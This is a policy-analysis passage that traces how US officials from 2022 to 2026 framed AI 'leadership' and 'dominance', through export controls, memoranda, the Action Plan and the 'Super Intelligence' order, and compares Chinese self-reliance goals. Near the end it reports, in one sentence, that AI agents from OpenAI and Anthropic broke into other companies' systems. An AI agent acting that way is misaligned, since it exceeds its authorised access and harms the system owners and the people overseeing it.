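A ban on finished chips alone would have given Chinese companies a strong reason to make their own, with American machines and engineers to help them. The controls on equipment and people were meant to prevent this. The rule also contains new "foreign direct product" provisions, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export*. Such provisions extend American licensing to some goods made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan may need a US license to fill a Chinese order.

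These measures suit a maximum lead better than a fixed one, because officials designed them to limit the level China could reach on its own. Still, the reasons they gave for the rule were about weapons. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes the Bureau's concern that China was "rapidly developing exascale supercomputing capabilities", meaning machines that perform a billion billion calculations a second. The Bureau said such machines have military uses, and it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make the chips inside them. It mentioned AI as one of the things the chips make possible. *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, from the law firm Wiley, also gives human rights abuses as a reason.

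The rule's stated purpose was to deny China computing power, and the Bureau did not claim that this would enable the United States to prevail. That purpose does not depend on a theory of AI leadership, since a government might want to keep computing power away from a rival's weapons laboratories even if its own AI industry were mediocre.

The under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls later described the purpose differently. At a CSIS event, he said the controls had "all been about" impeding China's ability to build large language models that could threaten the United States and its allies. He mentioned military command, targeting, logistics and autonomous warfare, and expected future models to help with cyberattacks and biological development. His emphasis on language models may partly reflect hindsight, since the rule came out almost two months before ChatGPT made them famous.

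A guest on *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, went a little further in explaining why being far ahead mattered. The guest argued that whoever has the better AI will have the advantage in both attack and defence in cyberspace. This comes close to a claim of decisive advantage in one domain, but the argument doesn't show that the advantage would last, since the other side could have the better model next year.

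The Commerce Department tightened the controls twice before Biden left office. The 2022 limits applied to chips that both computed very fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded with two models for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, whose slower connections kept them just within the limits. In October 2023 the department replaced the connection-speed test with one based on computing performance, which brought both chips under the controls. In December 2024 it added the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and more types of chip-making equipment, and put 140 more organisations on its list of restricted buyers.

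Each time companies adapted, officials tightened the limit. This fits an aim of getting the largest possible lead, but it isn't strong evidence of that aim, because officials who wanted a gap of exactly two generations would also have closed loopholes. China responded mainly by putting more effort into making its own chips.

### A licence requirement for the whole world

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department extended the controls far beyond China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revises the controls on advanced chips and adds a control on the weights of AI models. Weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

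The rule required a licence by default for advanced chips everywhere, with exceptions, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the limits. About 120 countries could buy chips up to a cap. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other adversaries could not buy them at all.

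The control on weights followed from the control on chips, because a rival that can steal a finished model has less need for the hardware to train one. But the department applied it only to the most advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not release the weights. Companies could still publish other models for anyone to download, in China or elsewhere. A government that wanted the widest possible lead in AI, whatever the consequences, would have had to restrict publication too.

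Sullivan had announced the approach three months earlier and summed it up as "protect and promote". He promised foreign countries broad access to computing power below the leading edge, for use in health, agriculture and manufacturing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's page on the rule, *Advanced Compute Resources*, likewise describes the rule's purpose as the "responsible diffusion" of AI. The administration was competing for customers as well as holding back a rival, and a country that couldn't buy American chips might turn to Huawei.

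Sullivan's one warning about irreversibility came in this context. He wanted to offer countries an attractive alternative before they went too far with Chinese digital infrastructure, because turning back could be "expensive and difficult". He was worried about lock-in, a familiar problem in telecommunications, but he still thought a country could turn back.

Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule. They never had to, because the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

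### The 2024 memorandum, clause by clause

The fullest statement of what the Biden administration thought a lead in AI was for is the memorandum of October 2024, which Biden signed before the last two rounds of controls. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, put leadership in the title. These are the clauses that bear most directly on what leadership means:

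| Section | Wording | What Biden was describing |
|---|---|---|
| 1(b) | "a decisive edge" | What US institutions had sought from radar, GPS and nuclear propulsion |
| 1(f) | "losing ground to strategic competitors" | The risk if the government is too slow to use AI |
| 2(c) | "preeminence" | One of two measures of American success |
| 3(a) | "avoiding strategic surprise" | One of three security benefits of leadership |
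| 3.1(a) | "competitive edge" | The American position in AI development |
| 4.1(h) | "significant advantages over competitors" | What the United States gains from having allies |

The phrase "decisive edge" in section 1(b) is the one most likely to mislead a reader who searches the text for strong words. Biden used it in the past tense, in a short history of how American security institutions dealt with new technology. He implied that AI could be next, but none of his three examples gave the United States a decisive advantage in the strict sense. Germany also had radar in the Second World War. The first American nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955 and the first Soviet one in 1958. Russia and China now have their own satellite navigation systems. In the next sentence Biden wrote that the same institutions had also built systems for countering adversaries who used advanced technology, so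 he assumed that adversaries would have some.

The memorandum's gravest warning is in Section 1(f). It says that the government risks losing ground if it fails to act "with responsible speed", and that giving up the American technological edge would "greatly harm" national security and weaken human rights and democratic norms around the world. But losing ground implies that the contest is still going on, and Biden did not write that the country would be unable to regain that ground.

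Biden was more specific about the benefits of leading in section 3(a). He wrote that leadership in responsible AI development makes useful security applications possible, brings economic growth and helps the country avoid strategic surprise, the sudden appearance of a capability it hadn't expected a rival to have. The last benefit is defensive, because a country whose laboratories are at the frontier will usually learn first what the technology can do and have more time to prepare for a rival doing the same. He also listed benefits for like-minded countries, such as joint work against misuse and accidents.

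According to section 2(c), technological "preeminence" would not be enough for success. The United States would also have to lead in developing effective global norms and take part in institutions based on international law and human rights. This is hard to reconcile with a belief in a decisive lead, since a state that could overrule every rival would need institutions much less. Diplomats may have asked for the sentence, and the officials who cared most about the lead may have accepted it.

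In section 3.1(a) of the memorandum, Biden described the American position as a "head start" and warned that competitors might soon spend more than American developers could match without government help. He then ordered an economic assessment of the "relative competitive advantage" of American AI companies, covering chips, capital, skilled workers, electricity and computing platforms. Sullivan had wanted to drop the word "relative" in 2022. The memorandum does not repeat the aim of the largest possible lead. Its nearest phrases are "preserve and expand" American advantages and "maintain a lead in foundational capabilities", and it does not specify a size for either.

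A search of the rest of the text found no stronger language. "Dominance" does not appear, and the only use of "dominant" describes the AI industry's current technical approach. "Decisively" occurs once, in section 4(a), which says the government is to act decisively in adopting AI. The text does not claim that a lead could become permanent or mention AGI or superintelligence.

Nick Bostrom argues that a small lead might become overwhelming through AI that develops better AI, and one clause in section 3.3 of the memorandum touches on this mechanism. Biden told the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the developers agreed. Along with chemical weapons and cyberattacks, the hazards to test for included a model's ability to "automate development and deployment of other models" with harmful capabilities. The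 classified annex may discuss the strategic value of such automation, but nothing in the public text describes it as an advantage for the country that achieves it first.

### What Sullivan and Brainard made of it

Sullivan presented the memorandum to officers at the National Defense University in Washington on the day Biden signed it. *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024) used more competitive language than the memorandum. He spoke of rivals who would love to "depose our AI leadership" and ended by predicting that the United States would "win the competition for the 21st century".

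He argued, though, that a lead in AI models could turn out to be worth very little. Even if the United States had the best models, he said, competitors could take the advantage by putting theirs to use faster. By this argument, having the best models is not decisive. He called the American lead "not guaranteed" and said AI might also erode American advantages in space and under the sea that had taken decades to build.

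Sullivan also acknowledged how little he knew about where AI was heading. Over four years he had asked scientists, company heads and civil society groups what to expect next. Some thought that AI capabilities would build on themselves and transform the world within the decade. Others thought that progress had plateaued or soon would, and that applying existing systems would matter most. He thought the government had to be ready for the full range of scenarios.

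This uncertainty may explain the 2022 aim better than a belief in a decisive lead does. If nobody knows how much a lead will be worth, or how fast a rival can close it, a wide margin is a kind of insurance. An official who gave the fast scenario only one chance in ten could still want the largest possible lead, because being behind in that scenario might be disastrous. But pursuing that lead means losing sales and giving China more reason to make its own chips, and the case for it is weaker if these effects make the US more likely to be behind in that scenario.

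This reasoning does not rule out a decisive lead either, and Sullivan clearly took the fast scenario seriously. After leaving office, he told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that his approach was to "compete like hell" while keeping the competition from becoming a conflict. He thought this approach could survive "even the advent of very powerful artificial intelligence". He would probably have been less hopeful about managing the relationship afterwards if he had expected the first country with such AI to prevail whatever the other did.

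In her own White House statement, Lael Brainard, then director of the National Economic Council, wrote that the memorandum "establishes" that leadership in the most advanced models will be "vital for our national security in coming years". Her wording is stronger and more precise than anything Biden signed. He wrote of leading in safe and responsible AI, in national security applications and in "foundational capabilities", but did not single out the most advanced models as vital.

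"Vital" also means necessary, not decisive. Most of Brainard's statement is about industry. She worried that AI production might move abroad for lack of public support, as had happened with earlier technologies that Americans invented and sold. Her remedies were chip factories, clean power, transmission lines and skilled workers, from AI experts to pipefitters. The United States had already suffered this kind of loss in chip-making, and the administration was spending tens of billions of dollars to reverse it.

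### No longer in force

Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. The replacement also cancelled the "associated guidance", and Trump gave officials 90 days to issue a new policy on how national security agencies govern their use of AI. The export controls rest on Commerce Department regulations, so replacing the memorandum did not repeal them.

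In the White House text, Trump complained that his predecessors had been bureaucratic, relied too much on single suppliers and made it hard for soldiers to get the newest technology. He did not accuse them of wanting too small a lead. The new memorandum nevertheless drops two of Biden's ideas about leadership. Biden had made bringing skilled foreigners to the United States a national security priority, but the new memorandum has hiring programmes and nothing on visas. It also has no counterpart to Biden's clause that measured success partly by global norms. On diplomacy, Trump asked the State Department only for a strategy to work with allies against threats from foreign AI.

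## Dominance as stated US policy since 2025

On 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump made dominance the official aim of American AI policy. Section 2 of Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), commits the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote national security, a competitive economy and "human flourishing".

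The word "leadership" appears in the order's title and in its opening section, where Trump wrote of maintaining and retaining leadership and solidifying the country's position as global leader. "Dominance" appears once. Trump defined "artificial intelligence" by citing a statute but did not define "dominance". He had written only of leadership in his first AI order, in 2019, so "dominance" was new, but he seems to have used it as a livelier synonym for "leadership".

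"Sustain" implies that the United States already dominated AI, which was doubtful if dominance means a lead that rivals don't seriously contest. Three days before Trump signed the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several reasoning tests.

The word "dominance" had a practical effect. Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's revoked AI order and to find any action "inconsistent with, or present[ing] obstacles to" the policy in section 2 of his order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or cancel those actions where the law allowed, or propose doing so. Officials had to decide whether a given safety rule stood in the way of dominance, which the order did not define. In practice, they probably asked whether the rule slowed American companies down.

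Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving the policy. The result was the Action Plan of July 2025.

### What the largest ecosystem is supposed to bring

The main argument on the government's website for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, is that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain "broad" economic and security benefits. The plan itself, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), uses "military" instead of "security". "Security" is a little vaguer and sounds less threatening, but the argument is the same.

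Under the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem wins. The plan doesn't define "ecosystem", though its chapter on exports lists hardware, models, software, applications and standards as the parts of the American "stack". The term presumably covers the companies that make chips, run data centres, train models and write applications, along with their customers. A country could have the largest ecosystem without having the best model. It could also build the first AGI and not have the largest ecosystem, if few people outside its laboratories used the system.

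The country with the largest AI industry is supposed to set technical standards because so many customers adopt its products. Suppose a hospital group in Indonesia buys American chips and writes its patient records system to work with an American model. Its engineers learn American tools, and a second hospital that wants to hire them has a reason to buy the same equipment. Makers of medical software then design for that equipment first. After a few years, a Chinese supplier may have to imitate the American product to sell anything, even though no government has ordered anyone to use it.

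This process is familiar in the technology business, but it is less certain than "will" implies. With the GSM standard for mobile phones, the standard came first and made the ecosystem large. European telecoms operators and governments agreed on GSM in the 1980s, when the American economy was the largest in the world, and it spread to most countries while American operators were still divided between competing systems.

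"Broad economic and military benefits" describes a large competitive advantage, like the one the makers of the most popular computer operating system have had for decades. That is more modest than a decisive advantage. The sentence doesn't mention what happens to the country with the second-largest ecosystem, which would presumably get some benefits too, or claim that the winner could overrule anyone.

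In a passage on testing models for dangerous abilities, the plan says that because America leads, the risks in its best models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". This is the plan's most revealing statement about how long a lead lasts, because it implies that rivals will soon match today's American models, even if American companies have moved on by then. Like Biden's 2024 memorandum, the plan treats early warning as part of the value of leading.

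### The space race and the epigraph

Three officials signed the plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. They wrote that the United States and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". The Commission had rejected this comparison four years earlier.

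Trump had already set a goal close to dominance in *Letter to Michael Kratsios* (Trump, 2025). The letter credited the Apollo programme with winning the space race and the Manhattan Project with fuelling the atomic era. According to the Benton Institute's *A Letter to Michael Kratsios*, Trump asked Kratsios how the country could become the "unrivaled world leader" in AI, quantum information science and nuclear technology.

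The comparison with the space race is evidence against the claim that a lead would be decisive. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon in 1969, but it launched the first space station in 1971 and remained a nuclear superpower for another twenty years. Winning brought the United States prestige and useful technology, but it didn't let Washington prevail in any other dispute with Moscow. The drafters probably chose the space race because Americans remember winning it, and few readers will have considered what the victory achieved.

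The comparison also fits the plan's methods badly. Apollo was a government project, and at its height NASA received more than 4% of federal spending. In the Action Plan, the government mostly removes obstacles for private companies, which pay for the models and data centres themselves.

The plan's strongest claim about rank is in a quotation from Trump inside the front cover. He calls it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which matches the strict meaning of dominance almost word for word. He adds that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power".

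The quotation comes from the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), which set up a panel to advise Trump on science. He signed this order on the same day as Executive Order 14179. The original text names AI, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology. The Action Plan replaces the last two with an ellipsis, so a statement about technology in general reads as one about AI, although the next quoted sentence still refers to breakthroughs in "these fields".

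White House staff used the same language for much smaller matters. In May 2025 the White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) presented an order on scientific integrity as a step towards "unquestioned American scientific and technological global dominance". A month later, after more than 60 organisations pledged to support AI education, the White House (2025) quoted Kratsios as saying that young people's interest in AI was crucial to "maintaining American technological dominance". Officials were by now following the precedent of energy policy and applying the word to many areas in which they wanted the country to do well.

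The plan uses "dominance" less often than its reputation suggests. Apart from the epigraph and the name of an energy council, the word appears five times, three of them in the introduction and none in the recommended actions. Journalists and analysts also used "supremacy", a word that doesn't appear in the plan. AFP's *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance* (2025) wrote that the administration saw AI as critical to "economic and military supremacy", and Ford (2025) used the word in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*.

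### Adoption as the bottleneck

The Action Plan treats having the best model as only part of leading in AI. It begins its first pillar by saying that America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world, but adds that the country must also lead in using them. A few pages later, it names "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organisations, as the main obstacle to getting the full value of AI.

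The plan's example is healthcare, where hospitals are slow to adopt AI because staff distrust or don't understand it, the regulations are complicated, and there are no clear standards for managing the risks. The plan recommends places where companies can test AI tools under relaxed rules, national standards for particular industries, and measurements of how much AI improves productivity at realistic tasks. It also calls for giving every federal employee whose work could benefit from a language model access to one.

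The government's web summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, states more bluntly that "ultimately, it is the uses of technology that create economic growth," along with jobs and scientific advances. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had made a similar argument to military officers nine months earlier. Trump's officials agreed with the Biden administration on this point, although they described its AI policy as dangerous.

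The same reasoning appears in the chapter on defence, which says the armed forces must adopt AI aggressively for the United States to keep its "global military preeminence". The Pentagon's 2019 strategy also treated AI as necessary for staying ahead. The plan directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing the adoption of AI tools by the security services of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries, which would make little sense if only the quality of the best model mattered.

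### How the three pillars would produce dominance

The plan has more than 90 policy actions in three groups.

| Pillar | Main actions | How they enlarge the ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Repeal rules that slow AI; consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal funds; support open models; train workers | More American companies build and use AI |
| Infrastructure | Speed up permits; open federal land to data centres; keep power plants running; bring chip-making home | American companies have more computing power |
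| Diplomacy and security | Export complete packages of American AI; tighten chip controls; press allies to adopt them | More foreign customers use American products, and rivals get fewer key components |

Only the second pillar's text says that dominance depends on something specific, namely electricity. American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, the plan says, while China has rapidly expanded its grid, and "America's path to AI dominance" depends on changing this. This implies that the United States was behind its main rival in something essential, which fits poorly with the order's promise to "sustain" dominance and better with the introduction, which describes a race to "achieve" it. The epigraph uses both ideas, "achieve and maintain". The wording seems to leave unsettled whether the United States was already dominant.

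The export programme is the clearest application of the ecosystem argument. Groups of American companies are to offer packages of chips, models and applications to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and government agencies are to help them find financing and close deals. Failing to meet foreign demand would be "an unforced error", because buyers would turn to America's rivals. Biden's last rule on chips had capped sales to most countries, but Trump's officials thought such sales usually strengthened the American position.

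The plan does not extend this reasoning to adversaries. It calls for denying them advanced computing power and suggests using features on the chips to check their location. It also recommends new controls on the component subsystems of chip-making machines, since existing rules cover only the major systems. If allied companies supply adversaries with goods that American companies are barred from selling them, the plan recommends that Washington consider tariffs and the rules that extend US licensing to foreign goods.

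The plan's support for open models is hard to reconcile with belief in a decisive lead. The plan acknowledges that these models are available to "anyone in the world", which includes Chinese weapons laboratories, but encourages them because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. It leaves each developer to decide whether to release a model openly, and the most capable American models have mostly stayed closed, which has reduced the risk.

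The measures against theft follow the same pattern. Data centres for military and intelligence work are to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. But for the companies that train frontier models, the chapter on protecting AI innovations recommends only that agencies work with developers against hackers and insiders, which is weak protection for a technology that could bring global dominance.

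### Whether dominance is a sensible aim

Kratsios defended the aim of dominance in May 2025, in a public conversation published by the Milken Institute (2025). He said the United States had to lead in the key technologies, get Americans to use them and, "most importantly", outpace adversaries who were "very much on a mission to try to catch up". This is a reasonable argument for trying hard, because a country that aims to stay only slightly ahead can fall behind if it misjudges its rival once. In 1949, for example, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb earlier than American intelligence analysts had expected.

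However, this supports a smaller aim than dominance. Adversaries trying to catch up are challenging the leader, so "unchallenged" dominance would require them to give up. The plan doesn't explain why China would, and its prediction that rivals will soon have today's capabilities suggests that they won't. Kratsios could answer that an aim needn't be fully achievable to be useful, and that agencies work harder towards a high target. That may be true, but it would make "dominance" a motivational word and a poor guide to what the government expects to happen.

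American supporters of the plan mostly defended its policies and said little about its aim. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, contrasted the plan with Biden's "fear-based" approach to regulation. The White House collected company endorsements, which the American Presidency Project reproduces. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, praised the plan's clear mission to win the race, and the chip designer Arm welcomed its support for exports and data centres. Both companies would presumably gain from a larger American ecosystem even if it never became dominant.

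Asia Times described the aim differently from abroad, writing that the plan "envisions a world controlled by all-knowing US technology". The plan describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and recommends research to change that, so "all-knowing" is unfair. The plan also offers foreign customers American products without requiring them to buy, and a country that downloads an open model can keep using it whatever Washington does later.

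"Controlled" is a better criticism. The plan says exports will stop rivals from making America's allies "dependent on foreign adversary technology", but an ally that buys the full American package becomes dependent on the United States. The deals must meet US-approved security requirements, and the plan threatens allies with tariffs if they undercut US export controls. A government in Seoul or Brussels might reasonably prefer American suppliers to Chinese ones and still want to avoid relying on either. The White House's implicit answer is that some country will supply the world's AI, and it should be the United States. That argument will be more persuasive to countries that fear Beijing than to those that mainly want a choice.

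### The word in later texts

By September 2025, officials were also using "dominance" to describe Trump's first-term AI policy. Kratsios (2025), in *AI've Got a Plan*, told a Senate subcommittee that the Action Plan built on the first steps Trump took "for American AI dominance in 2018", although Trump had promised leadership in the order he signed in early 2019.

In November Trump signed the order that created the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI and government data. E&E News reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* that 24 technology companies, including Anthropic and xAI, attended the first official meeting on it. The programme carries out one of the Action Plan's recommendations and reflects the same argument about use, because a model adds little to national strength if it doesn't help people make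 discoveries.

A White House order, apparently the December 2025 order on state AI laws, begins by claiming that American leadership in AI will promote national and economic security "and dominance across many domains". ThreatCluster, a security news aggregator, reproduces part of the order. Executive Order 14179 used dominance to mean a position within AI, whereas this order claims that leadership in AI will promote dominance in other domains, which Trump did not list. This is a stronger claim about the benefits of AI leadership than any in the Action Plan, but not much can be inferred from one clause at the start of an order about legal conflicts between Washington and the states.

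The language reached its peak in Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026. Three months later it had become much milder.

| Date | Text | Wording | Compared with the text before |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | "global AI dominance" | Stronger: the 2019 order said "leadership" |
| July 2025 | Action Plan | "a race to achieve global dominance" | Slightly stronger: adds a race with a winner |
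| Probably December 2025 | Order on state AI laws | "dominance across many domains" | Stronger: the payoff extends beyond AI |
| June 2026 | National security memorandum | "decisive and enduring AI advantage" | Stronger: the lead itself is decisive |
| 29 September 2026 | Executive Order 14434 | "at the forefront of a new technological revolution" | Much weaker: a claim of leadership |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | No claim about rank in its four commitments | Weaker still |

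Executive Order 14434, printed in the Hindustan Times article *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". In its purpose section, Trump called American companies and research institutions "world-leading" and wrote of "limitless opportunities" for the American people. He did not mention a rival. The newspaper explained the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image, and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

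The new name can mislead anyone who searches official texts for strong claims. In the literature on decisive advantage, superintelligence means a machine far more capable than any human, but in official US usage it now means the same thing as "artificial intelligence" did before. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order keeps the statutory definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. This includes simple programs, such as one that forecasts demand for bus tickets. An official who now promises American leadership in Super Intelligence is therefore promising no more than Trump did in 2019, when he promised leadership in artificial intelligence.

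The order gives Kratsios 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a legal definition of SI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. If Congress limited the definition to systems that outperform people, the same phrase would become a much bigger claim.

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord as one page long and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Lisa Su of the chip company AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

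The accord concerns whether companies can control their own models. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to make sure they don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An internal team is to check that the controls work, an outside auditor is to check them independently, and a board committee is to receive both sets of reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not specify a testing method or provide for a common government-appointed auditor.

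None of the four commitments mentions China, a race or dominance, and the signatories call the controls critical to "a safe future for everyone". The omission is weak evidence of Trump's views, because a joint statement with companies that sell worldwide was unlikely to claim national supremacy. The accord acknowledges that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", in contrast to the Action Plan, whose first heading is about removing red tape. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President J.D. Vance also praised cooperation with the companies as preferable to regulating them.

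Trump's spoken remarks that day were much harsher than what he signed. ETV Bharat's *'AI కాదు- ఇకపై SI'* (2026), a report in Telugu, says he described AI as a contest between the United States and China in which Washington is clearly ahead, with one winner, one loser and no second place. The Action Plan's "broad" benefits, by contrast, leave something for the runner-up. He still did not explain what the winner could do to the loser. The renaming order does not change earlier presidential actions, so the policy sentence of January 2025 still contains the phrase "global AI dominance", with the old name for the technology.

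## Self-reliance and leadership in Chinese policy after US export controls

As US officials moved from promising leadership to promising dominance, Chinese officials increasingly emphasized self-reliance. Leadership means being ahead of other countries, and self-reliance means being able to manage without them. A country can achieve one without the other. The Netherlands, through ASML, leads the world in machines for making advanced chips, but those machines need mirrors from Germany and light sources from California. The Soviet bloc built its own mainframe computers from the late 1960s, largely copies of an IBM design, but stayed years behind.

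Chinese leaders could pursue self-reliance in chips whether or not they expect AI to settle their contest with the United States. Even if they think of AI as an ordinary industry, they have good reason to make their own chips if a rival might stop selling them, much as many countries pay extra to grow their own grain. They would have more reason if they expected AI to settle the contest. How they describe being ahead is better evidence of what they expect from AI.

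### Both aims, from 2018 to 2026

Chinese leaders have usually stated the two aims together.

| Date | Text | On being ahead | On not depending on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Xi's speech to the Politburo | China "occupies the high ground in critical and core technologies" | Core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" |
| March 2021 | 14th Five-Year Plan | Reach the front rank of innovative countries by 2035 | Make technological self-reliance a strategic support for national development |
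| October 2022 | Xi's report to the Party Congress | The same goal for 2035 | Reach a high level of self-reliance sooner |
| April 2025 | Xi's speech to the Politburo | "win superiority in the field of AI" | "autonomously controllable" hardware and software |
| August 2025 | State Council opinions on "AI Plus" | No rank, but targets for adoption | "breakthrough innovation in AI chips" |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "a leading or co-leading position globally in more fields" | "decisive breakthroughs" in chips and other technologies |

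In DigiChina's translation of the 2018 speech, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, that AI has a "lead goose" effect, presumably because progress in AI draws other technologies along. He described the benefit as gaining "the initiative" in global competition over science and technology. He wanted Chinese theoretical research in the "front ranks", a position other countries could share. The South China Morning Post's *Develop and control* reported his emphasis on both the high ground and the need to keep the technology in Chinese hands.

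The phrase "win superiority" comes from CSET's translation of *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the state news agency Xinhua's account of Xi's April 2025 speech. The Chinese is 赢得优势, one of the three phrases Alastair Iain Johnston studied. CSIS translates it as "gain an advantage", which is the safer choice given Johnston's findings. CSIS also includes a sentence missing from CSET's version, in which Xi conceded "shortcomings and weaknesses in basic theories and key core technologies". He said this three months after DeepSeek released R1, when foreign commentators were mostly impressed by how close China had come. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reads his demand for controllable hardware and software as essentially a call for independence from foreign suppliers.

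The five-year plan of March 2026 matters most for the years to 2030. EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, provides an English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The plan puts the "leading or co-leading position" under the heading on self-reliance, as though being ahead were part of being independent. This arrangement comes from the CPC Central Committee's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), whose official English version describes a China that "keeps pace or even leads the way in many more fields". The Chinese expression, 并跑领跑, means running alongside or in front, so drawing level also counts as success.

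This goal is more modest than the one in the 2017 plan. The State Council had wanted Chinese AI to be world-leading overall by 2030. The new five-year plan ends that year, but its three chapters on digital technology don't repeat the target. Officials would probably have included it if they still considered it central, though the omission doesn't cancel the older plan.

The strongest language in the new plan concerns dependence. The drafters called for "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI appears instead in the next section, on frontier technologies, where officials are to "strengthen strategic technology deployment", speed up breakthroughs in theory and technology, and promote practical uses. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in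 tech and AI* (2026) nevertheless reported that China was pledging "extraordinary measures" in its bid to become a global leader in AI. In the plan, "decisive" describes progress in China's own factories and laboratories, not what a lead would do to a rival.

### What the AI Plus targets ask for

China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for using AI. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) aims for adoption of "new generation" smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, China is to have fully entered a "smart society".

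The State Council did not explain what these are percentages of. If officials count the share of phones in use that have an AI assistant, ordinary replacement of old phones could achieve most of the target. If they count the share of companies that give agents real work, 90% by 2030 is very ambitious. In the English version, China is also to "take the lead" in combining AI with six fields by 2027: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The Chinese word is 率先, "first", which most naturally means that these six fields should come before the rest of the economy. The sentence mentions no other country.

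Zhang (2025), in *China's New AI Plan*, called the targets more symbolic than rigorous because there was no objective way to measure them, but expected them to influence officials anyway. They soon did in Chongqing, a city-province of about 32 million people, whose government set targets in December 2025 of over 70% by the end of 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and over 80% by 2027. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) then adopted the national figure of over 90% for 2030. Without an objective measure, officials can choose how to count, so they have little reason to fear such targets. The Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* reports that local governments had tried out the idea for almost a decade before it became national policy, and that experts consider many current uses superficial.

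China could meet the adoption targets without achieving self-reliance or leadership. It could reach 90% with American chips and models, or get there a year after everybody else. The State Council addressed dependence separately, in a passage on AI chips and the software that runs on them. On leadership, Zhang noted that the drafters seemed to set China "against itself" rather than against other countries. By her count, they mentioned national security once, in a passage on domestic governance, while the White House mentioned it 24 times in its Action Plan a month earlier. They didn't mention defence at all. As with the 2017 plan, this partly reflects the limits of the State Council's authority.

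### Whose high ground?

In 2017 the State Council wanted China to occupy the 制高点 (high ground) of AI science and technology. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee applied the term to AI's use in industry instead, calling for China to 抢占人工智能产业应用制高点, "seize the high ground of AI industrial applications". The five-year plan repeats the call.

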